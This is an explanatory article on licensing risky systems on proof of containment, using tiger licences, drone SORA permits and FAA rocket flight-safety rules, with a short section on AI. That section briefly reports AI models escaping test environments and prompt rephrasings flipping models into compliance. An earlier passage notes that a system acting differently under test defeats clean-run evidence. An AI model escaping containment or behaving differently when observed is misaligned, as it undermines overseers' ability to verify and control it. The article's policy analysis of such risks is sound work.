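# Licensing autonomous systems on proof of containment

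## What it means to license a system on proof of containment

Licensing on proof of containment means that a regulator lets no one operate a hazardous system until they have shown that they can keep it inside a boundary, track it, and stop it if it gets out. Aviation regulators require something similar before they allow riskier drone flights. The rules for rockets, driverless cars, nuclear reactors and genetically engineered fish include stronger and weaker forms of the same idea. Lawyers and policy researchers now also propose it for artificial intelligence (AI).

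In Britain, anyone who wants to keep a tiger at home must first get a licence from the local council. Parliament introduced this requirement because the public was worried about people keeping big cats as pets, according to Ashford Borough Council's *Wild Animals And Zoos*. Under the *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976*, the council may not grant a licence unless it is satisfied that the animal's accommodation will prevent it from escaping. A vet authorised by the council must inspect the premises and report before the council decides, and the applicant pays a fee meant to cover the council's costs. The licence specifies who may keep the animal and where, restricts moving it, and requires the holder to insure against the damage it might do.

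### What a licence adds

A licence, or permit, is an authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. American law uses the word more loosely. The *Administrative Procedure Act* counts certificates, charters and even registrations as licences. So the document's name matters much less than who has to prove what, and when.

If the council only required registration, the owner would send in a name and address, and the council would know where the tiger is but have no grounds to refuse it. Mandatory reporting would require the owner to tell the council about bites and escapes, which would help it deal with future tigers. A product standard would apply to the manufacturer of the cage, who often judges whether the cage complies, and nobody would have to inspect this particular tiger or the garden where it is kept. Under liability rules, the owner would not have to do anything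 until the tiger had injured a neighbour, who could then go to court.

Licensing schemes usually borrow from all of these. The insurance condition in the 1976 Act, for instance, is meant to ensure that a licence holder who is found liable can pay damages. A licence also changes who bears the burden of proof. In a claim for damages, the injured person normally has to make the case. USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies* gives the American rule for licences, which is that the applicant generally has to prove eligibility to the agency's satisfaction. The difference matters most when the evidence is thin, because a poorly understood activity can go ahead under liability but has to wait under licensing.

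Requiring approval before use delays safe applicants as well as dangerous ones, and the authority needs enough expertise to tell them apart. Liability avoids both problems and gives a careful owner with money to lose a good reason to stay careful. It works badly where the damage could exceed anything the owner could pay, or where no payment would repair it, and approval before use is easiest to defend in those cases.

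### Boundary, tracking and halt

Containment means keeping a system, and the harm it can do, inside a stated boundary, even when parts of the system fail. The definition includes harm because a tiger can injure a visitor through the bars without leaving its cage. It includes failures because a fence that depends on its gate latch stops containing the tiger when the latch breaks.

The boundary is the limit the system must not cross. The tiger's boundary is a fence, a drone's is a volume of air, and a computer program's is the set of machines and networks it can reach. Somebody has to write the boundary down before anyone can test whether it holds.

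Tracking means knowing which systems are operating, where, and who answers for them. The tiger licence specifies the species, the number of animals, the premises and the keeper. Highland Council's *Dangerous wild animals standard conditions of licence* also require a count of the animals that died, left the premises or remained at the end of the year, and require the keeper to tell the police and the council at once if one escapes. A council will not notice that an animal is missing if it never knew the keeper had it.

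A halt is a way to stop the system even if the normal controls have failed. The licensing section of the Act requires a secure enclosure for a tiger but no proof that anyone could halt an escaped animal by recapturing or shooting it, and the Highland conditions in effect leave that problem to the police. This may be tolerable for one tiger, but there is no time to call for help when a rocket has turned towards a city.

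### How good the safeguard is, and how anyone knows

Suppose one owner has built a five-metre steel fence, but the council has only the owner's word for it. Another has a one-metre wooden fence, which three inspectors have carefully measured. The steel fence may be excellent, but nobody can be sure. The inspectors' measurements confirm that the wooden fence is too low to be useful.

Engineers distinguish between a safeguard's integrity and its assurance. Integrity is how good the safeguard is, for example how rarely it fails. Assurance is how strong the evidence is that it is that good. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades each as low, medium or high in its rules for drones. Under its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), the lower of the two grades is the overall rating. A safeguard with high integrity and low assurance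 is therefore rated low, as is one with low integrity and high assurance.

The grade of assurance depends largely on who has examined the evidence for a safeguard. At the low grade, the applicant declares that the safeguard is good enough, and the authority may ask to see the evidence. At the medium grade, the applicant normally has to submit the evidence. At the high grade, the authority or a body it designates verifies the claim.

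That last option is delegated review, in which a third party or, in some industries, the applicant's own staff do the checking for the authority. EASA lets a national authority either take a recommendation from an outside body and remain responsible for the decision, or give a designated body the power to issue the permit itself. The vet in the tiger example has the weaker role of reporting to the council, which decides. Delegation brings in expertise that the authority lacks, but it can also come close to letting applicants assess their own work. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites legal critics of the EU's AI Act who complain that it largely lets providers certify themselves.

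### The evidence

Whoever judges containment needs evidence. Design analysis provides some by working out how failures in the parts would affect the whole, such as when the latch sticks, the power fails, or the keeper forgets the padlock. It can cover failures too rare to wait for, but only those the analyst has thought of.

Tests can catch some of the rest. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology* distinguishes two kinds. In a functional test, the drone flies as it later will in operation. In an induced failure test, the tester deliberately breaks something to exercise equipment that acts only when something else has gone wrong. An emergency stop is equipment of this kind, so ten years in which nobody needed it provide almost no evidence that it works.

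An operating record comes from real use, so it includes surprises that no test planner would have arranged. The CAA lets operators use such a record to seek wider permission. In its example, an operator permitted to fly over areas of up to 500 people per square kilometre completes 3,000 hours without losing control. The operator may then get approval for areas ten times as dense, provided that nothing else about the operation changes and the denser areas bring no new hazards.

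The value of an operating record depends on what it includes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned moves and either allows them or steps in. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by letting a dangerous move through. A log that records only "failure" does not distinguish between these errors, and the paper shows mathematically that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Any safeguard that intervenes is also hard to assess because, if the car brakes and nothing happens, the log alone does not show whether braking was necessary.

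A safety case organizes the material into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the tiger, the top claim might be that the animal will not hurt anyone outside the premises. Narrower claims about the fence, the gate and the feeding routine would support it, each with its own drawings, tests or records. This structure makes it easier to find claims that lack support.

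### What a run without failures proves

Many applicants will offer the simplest evidence, that they ran the system many times and it never escaped. A short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Let *p* be the unknown probability that containment fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now ask how large *p* could be before a clean run becomes a surprise. The usual convention puts the line at 5%, so the limiting value of *p* satisfies

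(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it because a side effect that never appeared in a trial may still exist.

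An applicant can use the same equation to work out how long to test. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, write it as *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence and *R* the reliability to be shown. For 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence, that is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,995 trials after rounding up. If a system runs continuously and escapes at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no escape in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), and setting this to 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3/λ. Showing a rate below one escape per 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours without an escape.

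| Claim, at 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| 99% reliability per trial | 299 trials |
| 99.9% reliability per trial | 2,995 trials |
| Fewer than 1 escape in 10,000 hours | about 30,000 hours |
| No more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers, 2013) | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours |

Regulators use this arithmetic. The CAA asks drone designers who rely on flight testing for 30, 300, 3,000 or 30,000 failure-free hours, depending on which of four risk levels the operation falls into. The bottom rows of the table show where the method becomes impractical. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. Levy and Perl quote a limit of one failure per billion hours for critical aircraft functions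 such as flight control, and a single aircraft would have to fly for some 340,000 years to demonstrate it. Claims that strong have to rest mainly on design analysis. The two kinds of evidence can also reinforce each other. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a statistical method in which an assessor who already has good reason to trust a driverless car needs far fewer test miles to confirm that trust.

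Even where the number of trials is manageable, 95% confidence is a modest standard. Of twenty gates that each fail once in a thousand trials, one on average will pass the 2,995-trial test. An applicant who can repeat the test in private and submit only a run without failures will eventually pass. But an applicant who reports one failure needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995, even if nobody changes the design.

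All of this depends on assumptions, including that the trials are independent. A thousand uneventful nights with the same tiger behind the same fence are not a thousand independent trials. Salako and Muhammad call independence "only approximate, at best" for the successive decisions of driving software.

Conditions also have to stay the same. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and the CAA warns that a design change may void the hours flown before it. A developer that replaces its software every month and cannot show that the old hours still count would need at least 42 copies running nonstop to collect 30,000 hours before the next replacement.

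Somebody must also be looking for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, tells readers who see a report of zero harms to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long.

The system must also behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. A latch wears out at the same rate with or without an inspector present, but a tiger might leave the fence alone while people are watching and try it at night. If a system behaves differently under test, *n* clean trials put an upper bound only on its failure rate under test, however large *n* is.

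### Why the idea has reached AI

The case for licensing AI is mostly about timing. The United States created its Federal Aviation Administration in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that a government that waits for a similar accident with highly capable AI may be too late to recover from it. They describe "approval regulation", under which developers would have to demonstrate safety before training or releasing a model, much as the makers of aircraft, medicines and reactors already must. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, would also cover computing hardware, since a thief could steal a dangerous model before its release, but warns that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies. Licensing has become less hypothetical since AI models got out of their test environments in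 2026 and lawmakers drafted licensing bills, but it is much less clear what an applicant would have to prove. Levy and Perl point out that no major AI framework specifies an acceptable failure rate. They cite experiments in which small changes to the form of a harmful request switched leading language models between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. A containment system that failed 5% of the time would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 60 trials without a failure, let alone 2,995.

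## Drones: the containment requirement in European and British permits

Drone regulators have set the kind of number that Levy and Perl could not find in any major AI framework. A British operator who wants to fly a drone far out of sight, for example to inspect a power line, must first convince the CAA either that the drone will leave its permitted airspace less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or that no single failure likely to happen in its lifetime could take it outside. Where an escape would put more people at risk, the limit can be once in 10,000 hours.

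The operator makes this case through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators from around the world, wrote the method. It published the current version, 2.5, as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). EASA adopted this version for the European Union in 2025, and the CAA has adapted it for Britain.

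SORA applies to the "specific" category of drone flight, the middle one of three, in which operators need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. Small drones that stay low, in sight and away from crowds belong to the "open" category and need no permit for each operation. Drones that pose risks similar to those of crewed aircraft belong to the "certified" category and go through much the same approval as an aeroplane.

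The aim is to make drones no more dangerous to people not involved in the flight than crewed aviation is. JARUS translates this into fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, the limit is one per ten million flight hours where pilots keep their own aircraft apart, and one per billion where air traffic controllers separate them. The calculation excludes privacy and damage to infrastructure.

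### The zones around a flight

The drone does its normal work in a space called the flight geography. A margin called the contingency volume surrounds this space. If a gust pushes the drone into the margin, the crew has to bring it back or land it safely. Together, the two spaces make up the operational volume, whose outer edge the drone must not cross.

If the drone leaves the operational volume, the crew must end the flight at once, and the drone should come down inside the ground risk buffer, the strip of land around that volume. As a rule, the buffer is at least as wide as the operational volume is high, so a volume 120 metres high needs a buffer at least 120 metres wide. A fixed-wing drone may glide further, in which case the regulator can ask for flight tests or a calculation of its path.

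The adjacent area, where a runaway drone might crash, lies beyond the buffer. It extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. The operator uses the average population density there because a runaway could head in any direction, but uses the density of the most crowded spot inside the operational volume and buffer. Applicants can manipulate the average, so JARUS warns authorities to watch for those who enlarge the operational volume with land they do not intend to use, just to change what counts as adjacent.

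### From risk classes to a containment level

The operator first works out a ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. A drone up to 3 metres across, with a top speed of up to 35 metres per second, scores 4 where there are fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, 5 below 500, and 6 below 5,000. Safeguards can lower the score, and each point deducted represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. The operator can usually deduct one point if the drone is too light to break through the roof of a house, and one or two for a parachute, depending on how good it is and how strong the evidence is. SORA does not cover operations with a final score above 7.

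The air risk class runs from a to d and reflects how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. Class a includes airspace reserved for the drone, and class d includes the busy airspace around large airports. The ground and air risk classes each set a minimum specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL, and the higher of the two applies. A drone with ground class 4 in air class c, for example, falls under SAIL IV.

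| Minimum SAIL | Final ground risk class | Air risk class |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or less | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | – |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | – |
| VI | 7 | d |

The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance, crew training and the radio link. The higher the level, the less often the operation should lose control. The Dutch transport inspectorate's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* (ILT, 2024) assumes less than one loss of control per 100 flight hours at SAIL II, with the limit falling tenfold at each level to one per million hours at SAIL VI.

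Containment requirements run in the opposite direction. An operation at SAIL II may lose control ten times as often as one at SAIL III, so it may need better protection for the neighbours when that happens. This is the EASA table for drones up to 3 metres across, where buildings would shelter people in the adjacent area:

| SAIL | Crowds over 400,000 nearby | Crowds of 40,000 to 400,000 nearby | Smaller crowds, under 50,000 people per km² | Smaller crowds, under 5,000 people per km² |
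|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Not allowed under SORA | High | Medium | Low |
| III | Not allowed under SORA | Medium | Low | Low |
| IV | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| V and VI | Low | Low | Low | Low |

"Nearby" means outdoors within 1 km of the operational volume, and the densities are averages for the adjacent area. Separate tables for larger drones are much stricter. At SAIL I or II, a drone between 20 and 40 metres across needs high containment even if fewer than 50 people per square kilometre live in the adjacent area.

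### The official example, and a variation

JARUS and EASA both illustrate the method with a 2.5-metre drone that has a top speed of 30 metres per second and flies at SAIL III. In three minutes it could travel 180 × 30 = 5,400 metres, so the adjacent area extends 5.4 km from the operational volume. That area is mostly rural and suburban, with an average of 1,000 to 4,000 people per square kilometre and no large crowds nearby. Low containment is enough, provided the operator flies only where there are no crowds above 40,000 within 1 km and the adjacent area averages no more than 50,000 people per square kilometre.

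At SAIL II, the same limits would require medium containment. The operator could use low containment by accepting a limit of 5,000 people per square kilometre, which this area meets, but could not then fly at the edge of a dense city. If buildings did not shelter the people in the adjacent area, low containment would be available only below 500 people per square kilometre, so this operator would need medium.

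An operator can reach SAIL II by choosing a safer place to fly. Suppose it moves from land with up to 500 people per square kilometre to land with fewer than 50, in air class a or b. After the one-point deduction for sheltering, its ground class falls from 4 to 3 and its SAIL from III to II. The operator now has less to prove about its crew and equipment, but the suburbs a few kilometres away have as many people as before. With the 50,000 limit, flying over emptier land therefore requires stronger containment.

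### What low, medium and high mean in Britain

The criteria in the CAA's *AMC1 Article 11 Annex E. Containment requirements* cover the drone's exit from the operational volume and what happens afterwards.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | Less than 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, or no probable single failure causes it | Same as low | Less than 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, or no remote single failure causes it |
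| Once outside | Flight must end immediately | Same as low | Same as low |
| Leaving the ground risk buffer | No separate requirement | No single failure may cause it | Same as medium |

A "probable" failure is one the CAA expects at least once in a drone's working life. A "remote" failure is unlikely to happen to any one drone but will probably happen several times across all drones of that type. The requirements cover both the drone and the outside systems its flight depends on, such as satellite navigation.

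Test flights alone would take about 3,000 hours without an exit to support the 1-in-1,000 claim, by the rule of three, and ten times as long to support the stricter one. The alternative lets applicants argue from the design. This is easier, but an analysis of single failures can miss two faults that are dangerous only in combination, whereas a failure rate includes every cause of an exit.

Software needs separate rules because EASA treats an error as a possible cause of a failure, not as a failure itself. At the medium and high levels, developers must follow a standard the regulator accepts when building any software or electronics whose errors could directly send the drone beyond the buffer. The operator must also calculate the buffer more carefully, allowing for wind, parts such as propellers that might fly off, and how the drone moves once its containment system activates.

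The CAA lists four ways to meet the requirement that no single failure may carry the drone beyond the buffer:

- an independent flight termination system that begins to end the flight when the drone leaves the operational volume, much as some rockets carry equipment to stop a failed launch;
- a second, independent flight control system that brings the drone down in a controlled way;
- a tether that physically stops the drone from leaving the buffer;
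- a fail-safe health monitor that acts when something critical, such as navigation, fails.

EASA gives the first three as examples but does not mention health monitoring. A monitor is arguably the weakest of the four, because it can respond only to faults it detects. The tether is the simplest, and the CAA also accepts it as proof of high containment if it keeps the drone inside the operational volume. EASA still requires the line and its attachments to withstand one and a half times the largest expected load, and the propellers must not be able to cut the line.

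The other safeguards work only if they are independent of whatever has failed. Lightning, ice or strong radio interference could disable the main controls and the backup at the same time. The CAA therefore asks applicants to examine such outside hazards separately, since analysis of the drone's own parts alone would miss them.

### Who checks the evidence

| Containment level | European Union | Britain |
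|---|---|---|
| Low | Applicant declares compliance; the authority may ask for evidence | Applicant submits a design appraisal and tests its procedures for ending the flight; the CAA assesses the evidence |
| Medium | Applicant has supporting evidence, including flight tests or a validated simulation; a designer's statement may be enough for some designs | Applicant adds flight tests or a validated simulation of the end of the flight; the CAA assesses the evidence |
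| High | EASA verifies the design; the national authority or a body it designates checks the rest | The CAA assesses the evidence and continues to check compliance after approval |

Even for a declaration at the low level in the EU, the designer must appraise the drone's containment features and test its means of ending a flight, and the operator must test the emergency procedures. But the authority may never look at the results. For flights within the pilot's sight up to SAIL II, EASA lets a national authority grant permission without receiving the operations manual, provided the operator submits a completed table showing how it complies.

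In Britain, the CAA assesses evidence for containment at all three levels. The CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, in the version that applied until October 2026, let it accept a declaration instead for some other SORA requirements. A design appraisal can be just a written explanation, with diagrams, of how the system works and why it meets the requirement. Applicants pay twice, once before the CAA decides on the SAIL and again before it assesses containment and the remaining evidence.

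This matters for the drone in the official example, because thousands of people live within its reach and in the EU a declaration of low containment could be enough. The British approach should catch more weak applications, but with more staff time and higher fees. Reusing evidence is one way to reduce both. If the CAA has already certified a drone's design, an operator can rely on the designer's evidence, but must still show that its own flights fit inside the operational volume and conditions the designer assumed.

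### Why Europe lowered the requirement

Before version 2.5, European rules had two levels of containment. Every flight in the specific category needed the "basic" level. An operator usually needed the "enhanced" level as well if, for example, the adjacent area included a gathering of people or the adjacent airspace belonged to a busy airport. ILT argued that these conditions required stricter containment than the risk justified, and in September 2024 it replaced them for operators under Dutch jurisdiction.

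ILT assumes that up to ten kinds of failure could carry a drone out of its operational volume, each about once in 10,000 flight hours, for a combined rate of one exit in 1,000 hours. It estimates that 90% of runaway drones come down in the buffer, because gravity and the pilot both help to end the flight. With basic containment, a drone would therefore reach the adjacent area about once in 10,000 hours.

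Enhanced containment limits exits from the operational volume to one per 10,000 hours and adds an independent backup. Even an ordinary commercial backup that fails one time in 100 would reduce escapes beyond the buffer to one per million hours. ILT accepted that some flights need this further hundredfold reduction, but not that most of the flights covered by the old triggers do.

ILT also reproduced JARUS calculations on collisions with aircraft. In one extreme case, a drone working on the northernmost runway at Atlanta airport escapes under low containment and crosses the flight paths of four other runways, spending about 16 seconds in them. The estimated chance of a fatal collision is 5.28 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, about half the limit of 10⁻⁹. JARUS concluded that low containment was enough for the surrounding airspace even in this case.

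The calculation meets the limit only because it halves the result to allow for collisions that kill nobody, even though the limit applies to all mid-air collisions. Without the halving, the figure is 1.06 × 10⁻⁹, slightly above the limit. The conclusion may still be right, because other assumptions are cautious, including the share of runaway drones that would head towards the other runways.

European regulators came to the same view. EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023), a presentation on the draft of version 2.5, already described the containment requirement as lower than before. The new version also added a middle level, so an operator near a city no longer had to go directly from the weakest requirement to the strongest.

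A count of how often authorised drones actually fly away would make these estimates more convincing. ILT's ten kinds of failure and 90% capture rate are assumptions. If the buffer caught only half of runaway drones, five times as many would escape into the adjacent area. The CAA has been working with JARUS to supply newer accident data and check the assumptions behind the overall safety targets.

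### An escape with permission

One British accident shows how a permit can fail. In July 2019, the Alauda Airspeeder, a 95-kilogram demonstrator drone, flew at Goodwood in southern England under an exemption granted by the CAA. The pilot lost control, and the kill switch had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, and fell when its battery ran out. It landed about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its operating area, but hurt nobody.

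The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the operator's safety case contained untrue statements. The CAA had assessed the application without meeting the operator or inspecting the drone. Today's criteria require a test of the procedures for ending a flight even at the low level, which might have exposed the faulty kill switch. But an official who reads a design appraisal still relies on the applicant to describe the aircraft truthfully, and may struggle to tell a well-written false appraisal from a true one.

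### Tracking drones that people already owned

Once a drone has escaped, the authorities need to know whose it is. With remote identification, a drone broadcasts an identifier and its position by radio as it flies. People nearby can receive the broadcast, and the authorities can match the identifier to an owner. When the United States and the EU introduced remote identification, they also had to deal with the drones already in use.

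From September 2023, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required remote identification on almost every drone that needed registration, although it delayed enforcement until March 2024. Owners of older drones could attach a separate broadcast module. Without one, they could fly only in areas that the FAA had recognised for flying without remote identification, such as the fields of model aircraft clubs.

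Built-in equipment on a new drone broadcasts the position of the pilot's control station to the authorities, while an add-on module on a retrofitted drone broadcasts only its takeoff location. Pilots who use the simpler module must keep the drone in sight.

The EU made more use of grandfathering, or letting existing systems continue without meeting new rules. Since January 2024, drones in the specific category have generally needed remote identification, which owners can add to older models, and applicants state on EASA's application form which system the drone carries. In the open category, older drones without an EU class mark can still fly without remote identification, but those that weigh 250 grams or more must stay at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

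Both approaches rely on owners to comply. A drone whose owner never fits a module broadcasts nothing, and it may be hardest to trace when tracing matters most. Remote identification also cannot bring down a runaway drone, so it supplements containment but cannot replace it.

### The American rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

The United States has approved most commercial drone flights beyond the pilot's sight case by case. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to make these flights routine. The proposal includes certification of operators, remote identification, and technology that lets drones detect and avoid other aircraft (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*).

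The most disputed provisions would generally give drones priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in some controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A private pilot with an older aeroplane would have to buy a broadcast device or give way to drones that may be very hard to see. More than half of the comments in the original consultation addressed these right-of-way provisions, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, and the FAA took further comments on them in early 2026.

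An executive order had called for a final rule by February 2026. Pete Meachum, the Transportation Department's chief of staff, said at an event that officials took longer because they did not want to lock operators into today's technology or protect established companies, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Keller Cliffton, head of the delivery company Zipline, warned at the same event that uncertainty about the rules would drive away investors. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that by 3 December 2026 the final rule had been under White House review for almost five months, and that the FAA's legal deadline was 7 December.

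## Rockets: showing that a failed launch will be stopped in time

Congress gave the US government authority over commercial launches in 1984, long before the FAA began work on its general rule for drones. Since March 2026, every new licence has come under a single FAA rule, *Part 450—Launch and Reentry License Requirements*. An applicant must show that a failure is very unlikely to hurt the public, but not that the rocket will reach orbit. A large rocket usually has to carry equipment that can destroy it early enough to keep the wreckage away from populated areas.

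One licence can cover many launches of the same family of rockets for up to five years. Besides the safety review, the government checks the payload, the environmental effects and any threat to national security or foreign policy. The FAA has 180 days to decide on a new licence after it accepts the application. It said in November 2024 that it had met this deadline 98% of the time.

### The limits on public risk

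The main limit is on expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure. The limit is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 repeats of the same launch should cause no more than one casualty on average.

| Who or what is at risk | Limit for each launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, apart from people in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites | 1 in 10,000 expected casualties |
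| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| All workers at neighbouring sites | 2 in 10,000 expected casualties |
| Any one of those workers | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a hit by debris that could cause a casualty |

Nobody could confirm the first limit from launch records alone, because by the rule of three that would take about 30,000 launches without a casualty. The FAA authorised 204 launches and reentries in fiscal 2025 (Walsh, *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*), and at that rate 30,000 would take almost 150 years.

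Applicants therefore rely on models to simulate how the rocket could go off course, where it might break up, how the wind would carry the pieces and how many people would be underneath. The results must match the evidence from past accidents and tests or err on the side of caution.

The models also need a failure rate, and a rocket that has never flown has no record from which to estimate one. Until a rocket has flown twice, the applicant must take account of how other new rockets fared when developed and launched in similar circumstances. After two flights, the estimate must reflect the rocket's own record, including anomalies that did not end in an accident.

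### Four ways to control the hazard

Applicants can choose among four strategies and use different ones for different phases of a flight.

With physical containment, the rocket does not have enough energy to carry any hazard outside an area the operator has cleared of people. This is equivalent to a drone's tether, and it suits small rockets and short test hops. Wind weighting is for unguided rockets that go up and come straight back down. The crew measures the wind at different altitudes and tilts the launcher to compensate, so the rocket lands where it should.

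Flight abort means ending the flight when the rocket breaks a rule set in advance. If none of these strategies reduces the risk enough, the operator must do a flight hazard analysis, which lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard, from software errors to crew mistakes. The operator must then show that any condition that could kill or seriously injure members of the public is "extremely remote". This approach can suit a rocket with people on board, since blowing it up could kill them.

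An applicant may use another method if it shows "clearly and convincingly" that the method is equally safe. This exception does not apply to the limits on public risk.

### When to destroy a rocket

A flight safety system tracks the rocket and can end its flight. In the traditional design, a safety officer on the ground watches the tracking data and can send a radio command that shuts down the engines or fires explosives to break open the tanks. In an autonomous system, an onboard computer compares the rocket's position and speed with limits loaded before launch and gives the command itself, so the system still works if the radio link fails. But no officer is there to notice if someone loaded the wrong limits.

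Operators set these limits by following the rocket's impact point, the place where it would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. Suppose a rocket has veered off course and its impact point is moving towards a town at 2 km per second. If the safety system takes 3 seconds to react, the impact point will travel another 6 km. If debris could scatter a further 10 km, the limit has to be at least 16 km from the town, plus a margin for error in these figures.

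If tracking stops, the operator needs to know how soon after the last good reading the rocket could reach a limit by making the worst possible turn. If that time is 8 seconds, the system can wait that long for the data to return, but then it has to end the flight. It must also act before the rocket reaches conditions that could disable the safety system, if the rocket might then cross a limit.

Ending a flight is dangerous too, because the debris may fall on people whom an intact rocket would have passed over. The limits must therefore be set to avoid aborts that would increase the risk to the public. But an operator may not keep a doomed rocket flying towards people just to collect data on the failure, which the FAA does not count as a useful mission.

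### Stronger proof where more people could be hurt

A company could meet the limit on expected casualties even if one possible failure would injure 100 people, as long as it put the chance of that failure at one in a million. If that estimate were too low, the result could be a catastrophe.

Part 450 therefore adds a test that leaves out the chance of failure. It uses conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties assuming a particular failure has happened. The test counts only people in uncontrolled areas, where the operator cannot keep the public out.

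The table assumes a 5% chance of a failure that would scatter dangerous debris over a total of 1,000 square metres (0.001 square kilometres), and a safety system that prevents all harm when it works. Multiplying the debris area by the population density gives a rough estimate of conditional expected casualties, ignoring the protection that buildings offer.

| People per km² | Casualties expected if the failure happens | Safety system required | Expected casualties per launch without the system | With the system |
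|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | Highly reliable (section 450.145) | 0.005 | 0.000005 |
| 5 | 0.005 | Less reliable (section 450.143) | 0.00025 | 0.000025 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | None | 0.000025 | – |

The stricter standard applies above 0.01 conditional expected casualties and the lighter one between 0.001 and 0.01. At or below 0.001, the operator does not need a flight safety system to guard against a catastrophe. Nor does an operator need one if it persuades the FAA that the rocket has a good enough record.

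In the last column, the system works 99.9% of the time in the first row and 90% of the time in the second. Without a system, both rows would exceed the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch. A 90% system would not be enough for the first row, because it would leave 0.0005 expected casualties.

Even if the system is perfectly reliable, the debris from an abort may not cause more than 0.01 conditional expected casualties. In this example, so as to stay within that limit, the operator has to destroy the rocket while its debris would still fall where no more than 10 people live per square kilometre.

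Section 450.145 requires a design reliability of 99.9%, at 95% confidence, for the equipment on the rocket and separately for any equipment on the ground. The 90% figure, also at 95% confidence, comes from the FAA's draft guidance on the lighter standard, *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025). The guidance is not binding, and applicants may propose another way to comply.

The formula for a run without failures requires 29 successful tests to support the 90% claim and 2,995 to support the 99.9% claim. No applicant is going to destroy even 29 rockets to get a licence. The draft guidance instead treats the 90% claim as met if the applicant follows the guidance's design rules and passes its tests. The manufacturer exposes sample parts to harsher conditions than it expects in flight and then discards them. It checks every part that will fly for defects and tests the assembled system before launch.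 The applicant must count the equipment's reliability as zero if the equipment could not survive the conditions in which it might have to act.

This is a sensible way to test equipment that can work only once. But the reliability figure depends on the assumption that a system made of good parts, assembled according to good rules, will work. The draft guidance also leaves out the software of autonomous systems, where a single mistake could cause every backup that runs the same code to fail.

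### The rocket that took too long to break up

The first flight of SpaceX's complete Starship rocket tested that assumption on 20 April 2023, six days after the FAA licensed it under Part 450. Leaking propellant caught fire, the crew on the ground lost control, and the rocket began to tumble high above the Gulf of Mexico. According to SpaceX, the autonomous system gave the command to destroy the rocket and all the detonators fired as expected. But the rocket then stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds, by Elon Musk's estimate.

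Starship broke up over the sea, and the FAA received no reports of injuries. But the 40-second delay was much longer than the 3 seconds allowed for in the calculation. If the rocket in the earlier example had kept its engines running for that long, its impact point would have moved another 80 km. Part 450 requires operators to allow for the delay between the breach of a limit and the safety system's activation. Starship's delay came after activation, because the explosives did not break up the rocket as quickly as SpaceX had planned. Testing the detonators alone could not have revealed this problem.

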